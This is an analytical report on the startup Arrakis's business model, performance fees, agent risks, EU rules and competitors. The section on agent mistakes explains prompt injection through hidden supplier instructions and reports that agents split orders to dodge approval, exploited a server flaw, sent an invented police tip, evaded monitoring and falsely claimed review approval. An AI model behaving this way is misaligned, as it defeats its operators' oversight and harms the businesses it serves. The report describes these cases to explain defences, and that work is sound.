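The Next Web says "the central test" is whether Arrakis can extend this way of working beyond its first customers without its costs rising sharply. That depends on how much of each project Arrakis can reuse. Code that connects agents to a common ERP system should work for the next customer with the same system, and a routine for chasing late deliveries should work with some changes. Arrakis can't reuse one manufacturer's list of supplier names or its planner's private knowledge of which suppliers deliver late.

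Companies that can reuse their work tend to have higher gross margins. A software company can sell the same program again at little extra cost, and startups that promise investors software economics generally mean gross margins of 80% or more. A consulting firm has to pay more people to do more work. Accenture's gross margin was about 32% in its 2025 financial year.

In *The Palantirization of everything*, Andrusko (2026), an investor at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, says he thinks most startups that copy Palantir will end up as "Accenture for X". He argues that Palantir's engineers mostly assemble shared components such as data models and access controls, while many AI startups promise results from the first day, build whatever their early customers ask for, and hope to find a product in it later. He warns that copying only the on-site engineers leaves a company with thousands of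 one-off systems that nobody can maintain or upgrade. His questions for such founders include how many months of engineering a new customer needs, what would break if they signed 50 customers in a year, and what margin they expect on a customer in its third year.

Arrakis does well on some of his criteria. Its customers are large and their operational mistakes are costly, which can justify sending engineers. It does worse on whether customers have similar workflows and software, because it sells in six markets with about 15 people. Customers in all six do procurement, so a company that sold mainly procurement agents could reuse much of its work, but one that takes on whatever each customer finds most urgent, such as a cash-flow report for a shipping company, will reuse much less.

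It is too early to hold the on-site work against Arrakis. *The Uncomfortable Truth About FDEs*, by another venture investor, F-Prime, gives the rule of thumb that a product is badly designed if more than 30–40% of installations need a lot of work from engineers. Arrakis routinely sends engineers, so it would fail that test. However, Andrusko himself thinks it is fine for a startup to do whatever it takes for its first three to five customers. Arrakis has five, so the rule will be more informative when it has 15.

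In *Trading Margin for Moat*, Andrusko's colleague Schmidt (2025) argues the opposite, that it is worth giving up margin early for a position that rivals will struggle to take. He writes that agents only lightly integrated with a company's core systems often break, and that firms selling complicated AI products regularly reach $5 million, $10 million or even more than $20 million of annual recurring revenue within two years. This growth shows that customers will pay for the help, but consulting firms can grow quickly too.

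AI may also make custom work cheaper, since engineers can now have a model write much of the code. Andrusko accepts that this could bring margins close to those of software, but he argues that every firm would benefit equally and that dozens of startups with the same pitch would soon be competing with each other. This seems right. If custom code becomes nearly free to write, Arrakis will need reusable software less to keep its costs down and more to give customers a reason to choose it over competitors.

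The best recent evidence for the method again comes from Palantir, whose managers described four customers on its November 2026 earnings call:

| Customer | Pilot | Annual value of the later contract |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial materials company | Nearly $3 million | $29 million |
| Athletic company | $1.6 million | About $21 million |
| Home appliance company | $1 million | $15 million |
| Apparel company | $2.5 million | $11.5 million |

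All four customers paid for their pilots and went on to sign large contracts within 2026. Palantir chose which successes to report and did not say how many pilots led to nothing. It could also install software it had developed over two decades. But the table shows why a supplier might accept a low margin on a small first project.

Four technology companies committed about $9 billion to the same idea, placing engineers with customers, between May and July 2026, according to Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* (2026). The largest share was $4 billion for the OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI (2026) set up in May. After two acquisitions, it had hundreds of forward-deployed engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

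The backing for OpenAI's new company is only limited evidence that Arrakis's business can work. SiliconANGLE (2026) relays a report that OpenAI promised the company's outside backers a minimum return of 17.5%, so they could have invested without believing that on-site engineers are profitable. OpenAI can also lose money on the engineers and earn it back when customers use its models. Arrakis moves its customers to cheaper models made by other companies, so it has to make its profit on the engineers and its own software.

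Forrester also thinks the role is temporary. It expects companies to build such teams themselves, as Uber did when it sent 30 of its engineers to sit with its finance, legal and HR staff. Among other things, 16 small teams working for two months cut the time for one kind of financial report from two days to ten minutes. A family-controlled shipping company would find it much harder to hire such engineers, which gives Arrakis some time. But once Arrakis's engineers leave, the software has to be worth paying for by itself.

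Arrakis probably has a consulting firm's economics for now, as almost any company would with five customers and a product less than a year old. Comparing the weeks of engineering that the first and fifth customers needed would show whether that is changing.

### How a performance fee works

A supplier whose pay depends on results takes on some of the risk that new software will work without improving those results. Customers used to carry that risk alone, but Arrakis takes on about half of it. The contract then has to define what counts as a result, which can be unexpectedly difficult.

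Suppose the pump manufacturer from the earlier examples wants to send out its routine orders faster. To set a baseline, it and Arrakis take the past year's orders from the ERP system and find that the median order took ten working days from request to dispatch. A full year is a better baseline than the worst recent quarter because a bad quarter is often followed by a better one even without agents.

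They then agree that the same median, for orders under €5,000 from approved suppliers, has to fall to five days. They should also set a limit on errors, because skipping a check is the quickest way to speed up an order.

Attribution, deciding how much of a change the agents caused, is where most arguments are likely to start. Suppose the median falls to four days. Over the same months, the manufacturer abolished one of the signatures that every order needed, and at a second plant without agents the median fell from ten days to eight. The agents' share of the improvement is

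(10 − 4) − (10 − 8) = 4 days.

If the signature had still been required, orders would have taken about six days and Arrakis would have missed the target. Arrakis therefore earns the whole performance fee if the contract uses the raw figure, but nothing if the figure is adjusted for that change. Many companies have no second plant to compare with, so the contract has to specify in advance which changes count toward the fee.

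The length of the measurement period also matters. Three months may cover only the easy orders, but over two years a strike or a new ERP system could affect results more than the agents do. The contract should also cover delays caused by the customer, such as an IT department taking two months to give the agents a login.

Finally, if the whole $500,000 payment depends on reaching five days, both sides have a strong financial incentive to argue over a result of 5.1. A sliding scale of $100,000 for each day saved, up to five, would reduce the amount in dispute. In the example, Arrakis would receive $400,000 for saving four days.

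### One contract, then five

Suppose Arrakis charges $1 million for a project, half of it conditional on a target that it has a 70% chance of reaching, and the work costs $600,000 whatever happens. Apart from the half, these figures are assumptions. The expected profit is

$500,000 + 0.7 × $500,000 − $600,000 = $250,000.

If the agents reach the target, Arrakis makes $400,000. If they miss it, Arrakis loses $100,000.

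With such a contract, Arrakis would break even on average with only a 20% chance of success, and would make a small profit even if it failed three times out of four. The pricing is therefore weak evidence that the system delivers, although The Next Web reports that Quintanilla presents it as proof. The promise on F4 Fund's website would be much better evidence, because if the whole fee were conditional, Arrakis would need a 60% chance of success to break even and would lose $600,000 on each failure.

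With five such contracts, and results that do not depend on each other, the possible outcomes are:

| Targets reached | Chance | Profit if half the fee is conditional | Profit if all of it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | −$0.5 million | −$3 million |
| 1 | 2.8% | 0 | −$2 million |
| 2 | 13.2% | $0.5 million | −$1 million |
| 3 | 30.9% | $1 million | 0 |
| 4 | 36.0% | $1.5 million | $1 million |
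| 5 | 16.8% | $2 million | $2 million |

With half the fee conditional, the expected profit is $1.25 million, and Arrakis loses money only if all five projects fail. But the results may well depend on each other, because the five customers share a platform and a small team. If a single flaw could cause every project to fail, the chance of losing $500,000 would be 30%.

The table also leaves out staff who aren't working on a project. At the $250,000 a person assumed earlier, the $600,000 spent on each contract pays for 2.4 people for a year, so five contracts occupy 12 of the 15 staff. The other three cost $750,000. Including them reduces the expected profit to $500,000, and there is a 16% chance that Arrakis reaches two targets or fewer and loses money. With the planned 45 people, it would need 14 such contracts a year to cover its staff costs, before paying for any AI models.

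Fourteen contracts a year is plausible for a company of that size. However, an expected profit of $250,000 on expected revenue of $850,000 is a margin of 29%, slightly below Accenture's. To reach a 70% margin, Arrakis would have to cut the cost of a project from $600,000 to $255,000, mostly by reusing what it had already built. That would add $345,000 to the expected profit on each contract, whereas raising the chance of success from 70% to 90% would add $100,000. Reusable software therefore matters more to Arrakis's profits than hitting its targets, at least as long as missed targets don't drive customers away.

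### Paying for what is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains why a performance fee can backfire. In its model, a worker divides limited attention between two tasks, and the employer needs both but can measure only one. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, the worker shifts attention to it, because time spent on the other task earns no bonus. If the other task is essential, and the worker will do a reasonable amount of both without a bonus, the best contract may be a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure the first task perfectly. A familiar example is a teacher paid by test scores who drills pupils for the test and neglects what it doesn't cover.

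In procurement, speed is easy to measure, but it is harder to tell whether the agents chose good suppliers or whether the buyers understand the new system well enough to notice its mistakes. A fee based only on speed would push Arrakis's engineers to put speed ahead of good supplier choices and buyers' understanding, so an error limit belongs in the contract.

The fee may also work against the platform. An engineer with a deadline and $500,000 at stake has a strong incentive to write code that works only for this customer, because the target doesn't measure reuse. Arrakis's managers can correct for this, since the company gains from reuse later, but they will have to accept some missed targets.

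Performance contracts work best when the measure covers nearly everything the customer wants. Aircraft engine contracts often called "power by the hour", which date from 1962, come close. The airline pays the manufacturer for each hour its engines fly and does not pay separately for repairs. In *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (2012), Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues used maintenance data from a large engine manufacturer. After adjusting for customers choosing their own contracts, they found engines 25–40% more reliable under such contracts than when customers paid for labour and parts. The likely reasons were more frequent scheduled maintenance and more careful work each time.

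That is strong evidence that performance pay can change how a supplier works. But the manufacturer designed the engine, does the maintenance and has years of data on when parts fail, whereas Arrakis controls only part of a purchase and its method is new. Even an experienced supplier can lose income because of events it can't control. When airlines grounded their fleets in 2020, flying hours on Rolls-Royce's large engines fell by more than half, and the payments linked to those hours fell too.

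### How have AI companies' result-based prices fared?

Performance fees have done best in customer service. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges $0.99 each time its agent Fin resolves a customer's problem. Activant, an investment firm, thinks such fees work when the result is unambiguous, nobody has to negotiate over how to measure it, and the supplier controls enough of the work to deliver it. A resolved query meets those conditions fairly well. Citi's *Pricing agentic AI* adds that the saving is easy to see, because each query the agent handles is one fewer for employees.

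Suppliers elsewhere have been more cautious. Salesforce introduced Agentforce in 2024 at $2 per conversation and in 2025 added a price of 10 cents per action. Customers pay these charges whether or not the conversation or action achieves anything. By September 2026, Salesforce was combining ordinary licences with charges for results, according to Entrust's *Outcome-Based Pricing* (2026). The paper also relays reports that OpenAI offers result-based prices to selected large customers. Arrakis's half-and-half fee looks like a compromise similar to Salesforce's.

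Industrial companies often prefer a predictable bill. The software vendor IFS now charges them by the number of assets they run. In Techzine's example, an energy company pays for 400 offshore installations rather than for the 12,000 people and machines that use the data. A performance fee is harder to budget for, although a cap, such as $1 million, solves most of that problem.

S&P Global (2026) points out that results are easier to price in a plant than in an office. If an agent adjusts a turbine, the operator can measure the extra output in megawatts, while the value of an agent in HR or marketing is open to dispute. Even in plants, suppliers mostly charge for AI that recommends maintenance or process changes. They sometimes charge by the number of suggestions, which would encourage them to produce more. Arrakis has started at headquarters, where its fees are hardest to justify. Field operations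 would give it better measures on which to base its fees, but mistakes there can damage equipment or injure people.

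## What happens when an agent gets industrial work wrong?

Arrakis describes its agents' work as "mission-critical operations" and says it operates to "the strictest data and security standards". It does not name those standards in its press release, or explain which records its agents can change, who approves their actions, what the system logs or how a customer can reverse a mistake. Part of the new funding will go to security, so some of this may still be unfinished.

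Nobody has publicly reported an accident, a data leak or a costly error involving an Arrakis agent. This is weak evidence of safety because Arrakis has few customers, they disclose little, and its two known projects are far removed from operating machinery.

### What can a mistake damage?

The harm depends mostly on what the agent can change. These are four typical cases:

| Mistake | When someone is likely to notice | Can the company undo it? |
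|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure in a cash forecast | Within days or weeks, when the bank balance doesn't match | The figure, yes; a loan or payment based on it, often not |
| Wrong purchase order | Within hours if the supplier queries it, otherwise on delivery or later | Usually, until the supplier ships the goods or starts on a custom part |
| Missed maintenance task | At the next inspection or when the machine fails, perhaps months later | Yes, if someone finds it before the machine fails |
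| Changed machine setting | Within seconds if an alarm sounds, much later if only quality suffers | The setting, yes; damage or an injury, no |

A missed maintenance task is the hardest mistake to spot because it has no immediate effect. If an agent wrongly closes a work order for a worn bearing, the machine keeps running normally until the bearing fails.

Starting with office work makes physical harm less likely, but a mistake at headquarters can still cause a machine to fail. Suppose the pump manufacturer needs 100 seals for pumps that carry oil, and its agent orders the right size in EPDM, a rubber that works well in water but swells in oil. The order is within budget, the supplier is approved and the seals arrive on time. If nobody checks the material on delivery, the pumps start to leak months later at customers' sites.

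### Three causes of failure

The EPDM order is an example of a plausible wrong answer. Two rubbers may have part numbers that differ by a single letter, and a language model can pick the wrong one and produce a fluent justification for it. Simple rules catch an impossible date or an excessive price, but not a wrong choice that looks reasonable.

Another cause is an instruction hidden in a document, which security specialists call prompt injection. A model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish the two. A fraudster posing as a supplier could send a quotation with a line of white text on a white page, asking the reader to update the supplier's bank details. A buyer would not see the line, but the agent would read it and might change the details if it had permission to edit supplier records. The next payment would then go to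 the fraudster. In 2025, the security company Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed that flaw, but anyone who can email an agent that reads suppliers' messages can still try to give it hidden instructions.

Engineers can reduce the risk by splitting the work between two models. The first reads the quotation but has no tools, and can pass on only a price, a quantity and a date. The second can place orders but never receives the document. A dishonest supplier can still quote a false price, as it could to a human buyer, but it can't use those three fields to send instructions to the model that places orders.

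An agent may also work around a restriction to finish its task. If orders above €5,000 need a manager's approval, an agent told to buy €8,000 of valves today could place two orders of €4,000. Human buyers sometimes do this too, and auditors look for it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes real cases of such behaviour. The company found that its Claude models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when they should not have, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some cases involved US federal, state and local agency websites. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that the server belonged to a university and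 that the form was a police department's tip line, to which Claude sent an invented tip.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but Rijo reports that it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. It did not publish how many incidents occurred or in what share of runs, so outsiders can't estimate how common they are. The findings matter to Arrakis's customers because their first agents may run on Claude.

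*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that, of 8,600 real sessions with programming agents, about 2% contained severe cases of overstating success and about 2% contained severe cases of evading monitoring. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation, and some falsely reported that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Zhang works for Transluce, which offers a tool for finding such behaviour. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents do this when making purchases, but at a rate of 2%, a company whose agents made 100 purchases a day would have two such cases daily.

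### Permissions, logs and reversal

Limited permissions are the most dependable safeguard because they work even if the model ignores its instructions and nobody is watching. A model can ignore an instruction not to change bank details, but it can't change them if its login doesn't allow it to. The limits belong in the ERP system or the harness, where the agent can't alter them. They should also cover totals, because a limit of €5,000 per order would still allow 50 orders of €4,000, worth €200,000. A daily limit of €20,000 would stop the agent after five.

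A log should record what happened rather than what the agent reported. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used an agent to order a pizza and side dishes online. The agent's log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. In an industrial company, the harness should therefore take its log entries from the ERP system's records.

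An ERP system can cancel an order or post a correcting entry, but nobody can recall an email that a supplier has already read. Holding outgoing orders for an hour would give staff and software time to spot a duplicate. The company also needs a way to find every record that a faulty rule has changed, since it may change hundreds before anyone notices.

### Do people who approve many actions still catch errors?

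People often fail to catch an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with an AI agent. Two of the tasks contained a planted mistake that the visible automatic checks did not detect. In one, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, a mistake a cash-flow agent might also make. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden mistakes. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result four or five out of five.

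In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required test, but many only reran an example that could not reveal the mistake. The seven advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the mistakes and the six beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. These groups are small, but the result suggests that experience in buying matters more for checking an agent's purchases than knowing the new software well.

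Participants were more alert after an obvious failure, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is based on only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive.

Clearer displays may not help much either. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned how an agent presented its work, their 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

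People also become less likely to block dangerous commands as they review more requests. Users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Hyrax, a software website, reports that when Anthropic tested people with dangerous commands, they blocked 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. That share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

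An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. If its misses are independent of people's, the two together would miss

0.864 × 0.11 = 9.5%,

compared with 11% for the classifier alone, so human approval adds little. Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it supports letting its agent work with fewer interruptions. A classifier may also do worse in purchasing, because a command that deletes a database looks dangerous and an order for the wrong rubber does not.

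Approval can be meaningless if the request doesn't explain what the agent's action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A buyer would have the same trouble with a request to "update record 48213" if the update meant accepting 200 seals three weeks late.

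Asking people to approve fewer actions may work better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Microsoft's argument that only high-impact or uncertain actions should need a person's approval. It also cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attackers tiring reviewers or showing them harmless-looking summaries. People seem to think harder about plans than about single steps. Hyrax reports that users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of its plans, though some of these rejections may reflect taste rather than errors.

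Fewer requests also give people more time to check each one. In the programming experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. A purchase order should be quicker to check than a program, but at 10.8 minutes each, checking 100 orders would take 18 hours, while checking only the ten riskiest would take less than two hours.

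The other 90 would still need random checks, because a filter for risky orders would let the EPDM seals through. The company could also add a few deliberately wrong orders, which the harness would block if a buyer approved them. These orders would show how many mistakes the buyers catch, and whether that number falls as they get used to the agent. Airports test their staff in a similar way by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can eventually lose the knowledge they need to judge the work. At the shipping company, operators could forget what a normal cash-flow report looks like.

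### When an agent can reach a machine

The main official guidance on AI near industrial equipment is *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published in December 2025 by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC. Agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand also contributed. The guidance is non-binding advice for owners of critical infrastructure, but much of it would suit an ordinary factory.

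The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They expect them to work mainly in the business network, on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models run closer to the equipment. They prefer systems in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no permanent connection back into the plant. An attacker who takes control of the agent through a hidden instruction then has no direct route to the machines.

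If AI does control equipment, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise limiting what it can do without a person, testing it away from live production and keeping a way to return to manual or conventional control. Logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity, so investigators can tell them from an employee's. The agencies also advise buyers to get the right to switch AI features off, and to require suppliers to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Arrakis's customers could ask for both now, even for office work.

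The agencies acknowledge that people are an imperfect safeguard, since false alarms distract operators and relying on AI can erode their skills. Protection that depends on neither the agent nor the operator is therefore especially valuable. For example, a mechanical relief valve opens at a set pressure regardless of what the software does or what a person has approved.

In July 2026, Krans and Idzikowski predicted that agents would test control changes on digital twins, software copies of the equipment, before engineers let them act on narrow, well-understood processes. They warned that a model reliable in normal conditions can fail at physical extremes. They also said that engineers and operators were already experimenting with AI tools, often without clear company rules, so some plants may have agents near their controls before managers decide to allow it.

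### Which European rules could apply?

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI largely according to its use. The permitted uses with the strictest rules, called high-risk, include AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is, roughly, a part that protects people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Suppliers of such systems must manage the risks, test and document the system, build in logging, and design it so that people can oversee it. Under the Act, those people should also be aware of their tendency to rely too much on the AI.

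These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028.

A cash-flow or procurement agent probably falls outside the high-risk class, even if it is marketed as "mission-critical", a term with no meaning in the Act. A wrong forecast can cost a shipping company a lot of money, but the forecast has no safety function, and neither shipping nor pump manufacturing is on the list of critical infrastructure. Even at an electricity company, an agent that buys spare parts would probably not be high-risk, but one that decides which alarms control-room operators see could be.

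The high-risk class also includes AI that allocates work based on people's individual behaviour or monitors their performance. An agent that assigns repairs to technicians based on their past results could therefore qualify, even if it controls no machinery.

One lighter duty under the Act probably does apply to a procurement agent. Since 2 August 2026, companies that supply AI that deals directly with people have had to make sure those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that emails suppliers would presumably have to identify itself as AI. Arrakis's London office does not exempt the company, because the Act covers any company that supplies AI to the EU, wherever it is based.

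Other European laws cover machinery and cybersecurity:

| Law | Date | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Machine makers, and anyone who substantially modifies a machine |
| NIS2 Directive | National laws due by October 2024 | Mostly medium-sized and large companies in sectors such as energy, transport, water and parts of manufacturing |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Some reporting since 11 September 2026, most duties from 11 December 2027 | Mainly makers of software and connected devices |

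The Machinery Regulation matters if Arrakis moves into field operations. Connecting an agent to a press and letting it change the force may create a hazard the manufacturer didn't foresee. If the press then needs new protective measures, whoever connected the agent can take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

NIS2 applies mainly to Arrakis's customers, who must manage the security of their suppliers and give an early warning of serious incidents within 24 hours. They will therefore need much of the information on access and logs that Arrakis has not published. The Cyber Resilience Act may apply to Arrakis itself, depending on how it delivers its software. The Act covers software sold as a product, but generally not a service that runs entirely on the supplier's servers.

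### Who pays for the mistake?

Suppose the pump manufacturer has to replace the EPDM seals in 100 pumps, at $2,000 per pump. The seals cost only €1,200, but the repairs cost $200,000. The manufacturer pays first, because its customers bought the pumps from it. Blaming the software is unlikely to help. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for giving a passenger wrong advice, and ordered the airline to pay.

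The manufacturer's claim against Arrakis, the installer, depends mainly on their contract, which is private. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees and exclude lost profits. Under such terms, the manufacturer with the $1 million contract in the earlier example could recover the $200,000 of repairs, but not the cost of a $5 million shutdown.

If a buyer clicked "approve", Arrakis could also argue that the customer made the decision, even though people who approve many actions miss a lot of mistakes. A careful contract would define what approval covers. It might make the customer responsible for the choice of supplier, for example, and Arrakis responsible for matching the part number to the specification.

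The model supplier will probably pay the least. If its liability is also capped at a year's fees, a claim over the late-delivery agent, which costs $630 a month to run, would be limited to $7,560. A company that downloads an open-weight model may have no claim against the model's maker, since common open licences provide the model without a warranty.

New EU rules on defective products will not help the manufacturer much either, because only individuals can claim and the rules exclude damage to property used solely for work. The manufacturer could not use them to recover its $200,000. The rules cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treat software as a product. A technician injured by a leaking pump could claim under them without proving that the product's maker was careless.

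A performance fee does not solve the problem, because it depends on typical results, while the largest losses come from rare mistakes. If the target is the median time to place an order, one disastrous order in 1,000 hardly changes the median, and Arrakis still earns the full $500,000. Even if Arrakis lost that fee because of the mistake, the customer would bear any loss above $500,000 unless the contract gave it a further claim. The promise on F4 Fund's website that customers pay only for value limits their fees but does not cover Arrakis's liability for losses an agent causes.

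Customers therefore need a separate clause on losses, with insurance to back it. An uninsured promise to cover a $20 million loss would be worth little from a company as small as Arrakis.

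## Who competes with Arrakis, and how does it differ?

Customers who doubt whether a 15-person company could pay for a serious mistake can buy similar work from much larger suppliers. Kahn names Palantir, the consulting firms Accenture and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), and Prometheus, a startup that Jeff Bezos co-founded. He says the "frontier labs", which build the most advanced AI models, are "circling too". Makers of ERP and factory software are adding agents to products that industrial companies already own, and several startups sell AI for one part of an industrial business.

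These companies don't all compete for the same contracts. A shipping company that wants a daily cash report could hire Palantir or Accenture to build one, but Prometheus has nothing to offer it.

### Palantir

Quintanilla told Kahn that Palantir is "a fantastic company" but is 20 years old, has "a very hefty price point" and uses technology that is "starting to become legacy".

He is probably right about the price. Even the pilots Palantir described in November cost at least $1 million each, and its average revenue per American commercial customer rose 88% in a year, according to the transcript from 6ix. Arrakis's prices are private, but a company its size can survive on contracts too small to interest Palantir.

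The claim that Palantir's technology is becoming legacy is much weaker. *Nvidia and Palantir are selling a sovereign AI stack* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a supply-chain product that the two companies launched in September. It combines Palantir's software with Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of open-weight models, and a program that searches for the best plan within given limits. Customers can run the product on their own premises. It relies on Palantir's Ontology, a map of the business that links suppliers, parts, orders and other items to their records.

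NVIDIA is the first customer. A single rack of its Vera Rubin computers has 1.3 million parts, and the company needs to know which shortage is holding up production. NVIDIA trained a small Nemotron model on records of past decisions about allocating supplies, including the reasons and the results. The model made the right decision in 86.7% of test cases, compared with 17.5% before training and 55.5% for a much larger Nemotron model. When staff accept, edit or overrule its recommendations, the system saves their choices for later training.

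The small model made less than a third as many errors as the large one, a gain within the range that Quintanilla claims for his harness. But NVIDIA sells both models and measured them on a development benchmark, which engineers use while building a system, so the small model may do worse on new decisions. The comparison also leaves out the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic that a customer might use instead.

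Palantir's other customers report similar results. L3Harris, an American defence contractor, tuned open models on its own data and found that in less than 48 hours the result outperformed the leading model it had been using, at 95% lower cost. Palantir's managers relayed this on their earnings call and described the saving as preliminary.

Constellation Research's *Palantir, Nvidia bring Nemotron open models to sovereign AI* adds that Palantir will run these models in harnesses designed for particular industries. Palantir therefore already sells much of what Arrakis offers, including cheaper models, a specialised harness and a way to learn from corrections. It doesn't develop its own large language models, as The Information points out, so it also has little reason to tie customers to one. Nemotron is an American alternative for customers that refuse Chinese models.

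Palantir's sales don't suggest that buyers consider its software outdated. Revenue from American companies rose 148% to $984 million in the third quarter of 2026, and Gerut reports that Palantir expects total revenue of about $8.53 billion for the year. The value of the contracts it signed rose only 6%, which may be an early sign of slower growth or may only reflect the timing of a few large deals. Strong sales can't show whether old code will hold Palantir back in five years. Former Palantir employees, who make up about half of Arrakis's team, may know more about that than outsiders do, but they also have an interest in saying it will.

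Arrakis may have an advantage with European customers. Palantir and NVIDIA call their product "sovereign", but Stanciuc observes that the customer controls only its data, while the two American companies supply the software, the models and the chips. Arrakis can offer French models and engineers in London and Paris. However, its parent company appears to be registered in Delaware, and a customer would still depend on Arrakis's harness.

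### Consulting firms

Quintanilla criticises consulting firms, saying they often still have an incentive to charge for consultants' hours or outsourced labour. If a firm charges $300 an hour for a project that takes 2,000 hours, and AI halves the time, its revenue falls from $600,000 to $300,000. A supplier paid partly for results benefits from finishing early.

The same is true of a consulting firm that charges a fixed price, as strategy firms often do, or a fee that depends on results. Michael Birshan, a senior partner at McKinsey, said in 2025 that about a quarter of the firm's fees depended on results. Quintanilla's argument therefore applies to only some consulting contracts, and a customer can avoid the problem by negotiating a different kind of fee.

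Consulting firms also have a reason to prefer large projects, because they have large staffs to keep busy. Accenture employs more than 700,000 people and has annual revenue of about $70 billion. Quintanilla was presumably selling an alternative to sweeping projects, but his report of fatigue with them is believable given the poor record of large ERP projects.

A large firm can offer a customer more security than Arrakis can. Accenture could pay a $20 million claim without much difficulty, and it will still exist in five years. It may even have installed the ERP system that the agents must work with. Quintanilla said that consultants solve problems with people as "the key enabler", while Arrakis uses "software and human". For now, Arrakis also depends heavily on its engineers.

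### Prometheus and the design of products

Prometheus is by far the best-funded startup on the list. In June 2026 it raised $12 billion at a $41 billion valuation from investors including JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, according to *Bezos's Prometheus raises $12B at $41B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). An article on the Chinese news site ifeng, *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI* (宇航猿, 2026), puts Prometheus's total funding at about $14.5 billion, nearly 400 times that of Arrakis, and its staff at about 250.

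It aims to build an "artificial general engineer", an AI system that designs physical products. Bezos said in November that the system can design an analogue chip, a radio device or a valve in 12 hours, work that used to take 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months. His space company, Blue Origin, is testing the system on two projects. Bezos controls both companies, and neither has published results that outsiders could check.

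Quintanilla used Airbus to explain the difference, telling Kahn that Prometheus would build AI for "the core engineering of building an aircraft", while Arrakis wants "to take care of everything around it". A model that designs a better valve doesn't help a buyer work out which supplier will deliver it on time. The distinction fits what is publicly known. Axios' *Jeff Bezos wants to change manufacturing with AI* (2026) reported that Prometheus works on what happens before production and isn't trying to automate factories.

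Prometheus could still move into operations by buying manufacturers. In March, Bloomberg's *Bezos Seeks $100 Billion to Use AI in Manufacturing, WSJ Says* (2026) relayed a report that Bezos was in talks to raise a $100 billion fund to acquire manufacturing companies and equip them with AI. Prometheus declined to discuss this in June but acknowledged that there is no "Internet of manufacturing data" to train a model on, according to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026). Factories under the same ownership could supply some of that data. If they also used in-house AI for purchasing and planning, Arrakis would lose them as potential customers.

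### Mistral as supplier and rival

Mistral makes some of the open-weight models that Arrakis uses, but it also wants to work with manufacturers directly. In May 2026 it agreed to buy Emmi AI, an Austrian startup with more than 30 researchers and engineers. Mistral AI's *Emmi joins Mistral to accelerate the AI-native industry* (2026) describes Mistral as "the leading AI transformation partner for industrial enterprises".

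Emmi's models simulate physical processes such as airflow, heat transfer and stress in materials. Engineers normally use programs that solve the equations of physics for thousands of small pieces of an object, which can take hours. Emmi trains a neural network on their results, and the network can estimate the answer for a new design in seconds, with some loss of detail. An engineer can try many more wing shapes in a day and run the slow program only on the best ones. The Next Web's *Mistral buys Vienna’s Emmi AI to put physics into its industrial pitch* (2026) reports that Emmi had raised €15 million in 2025. The price Mistral paid for Emmi is not public.

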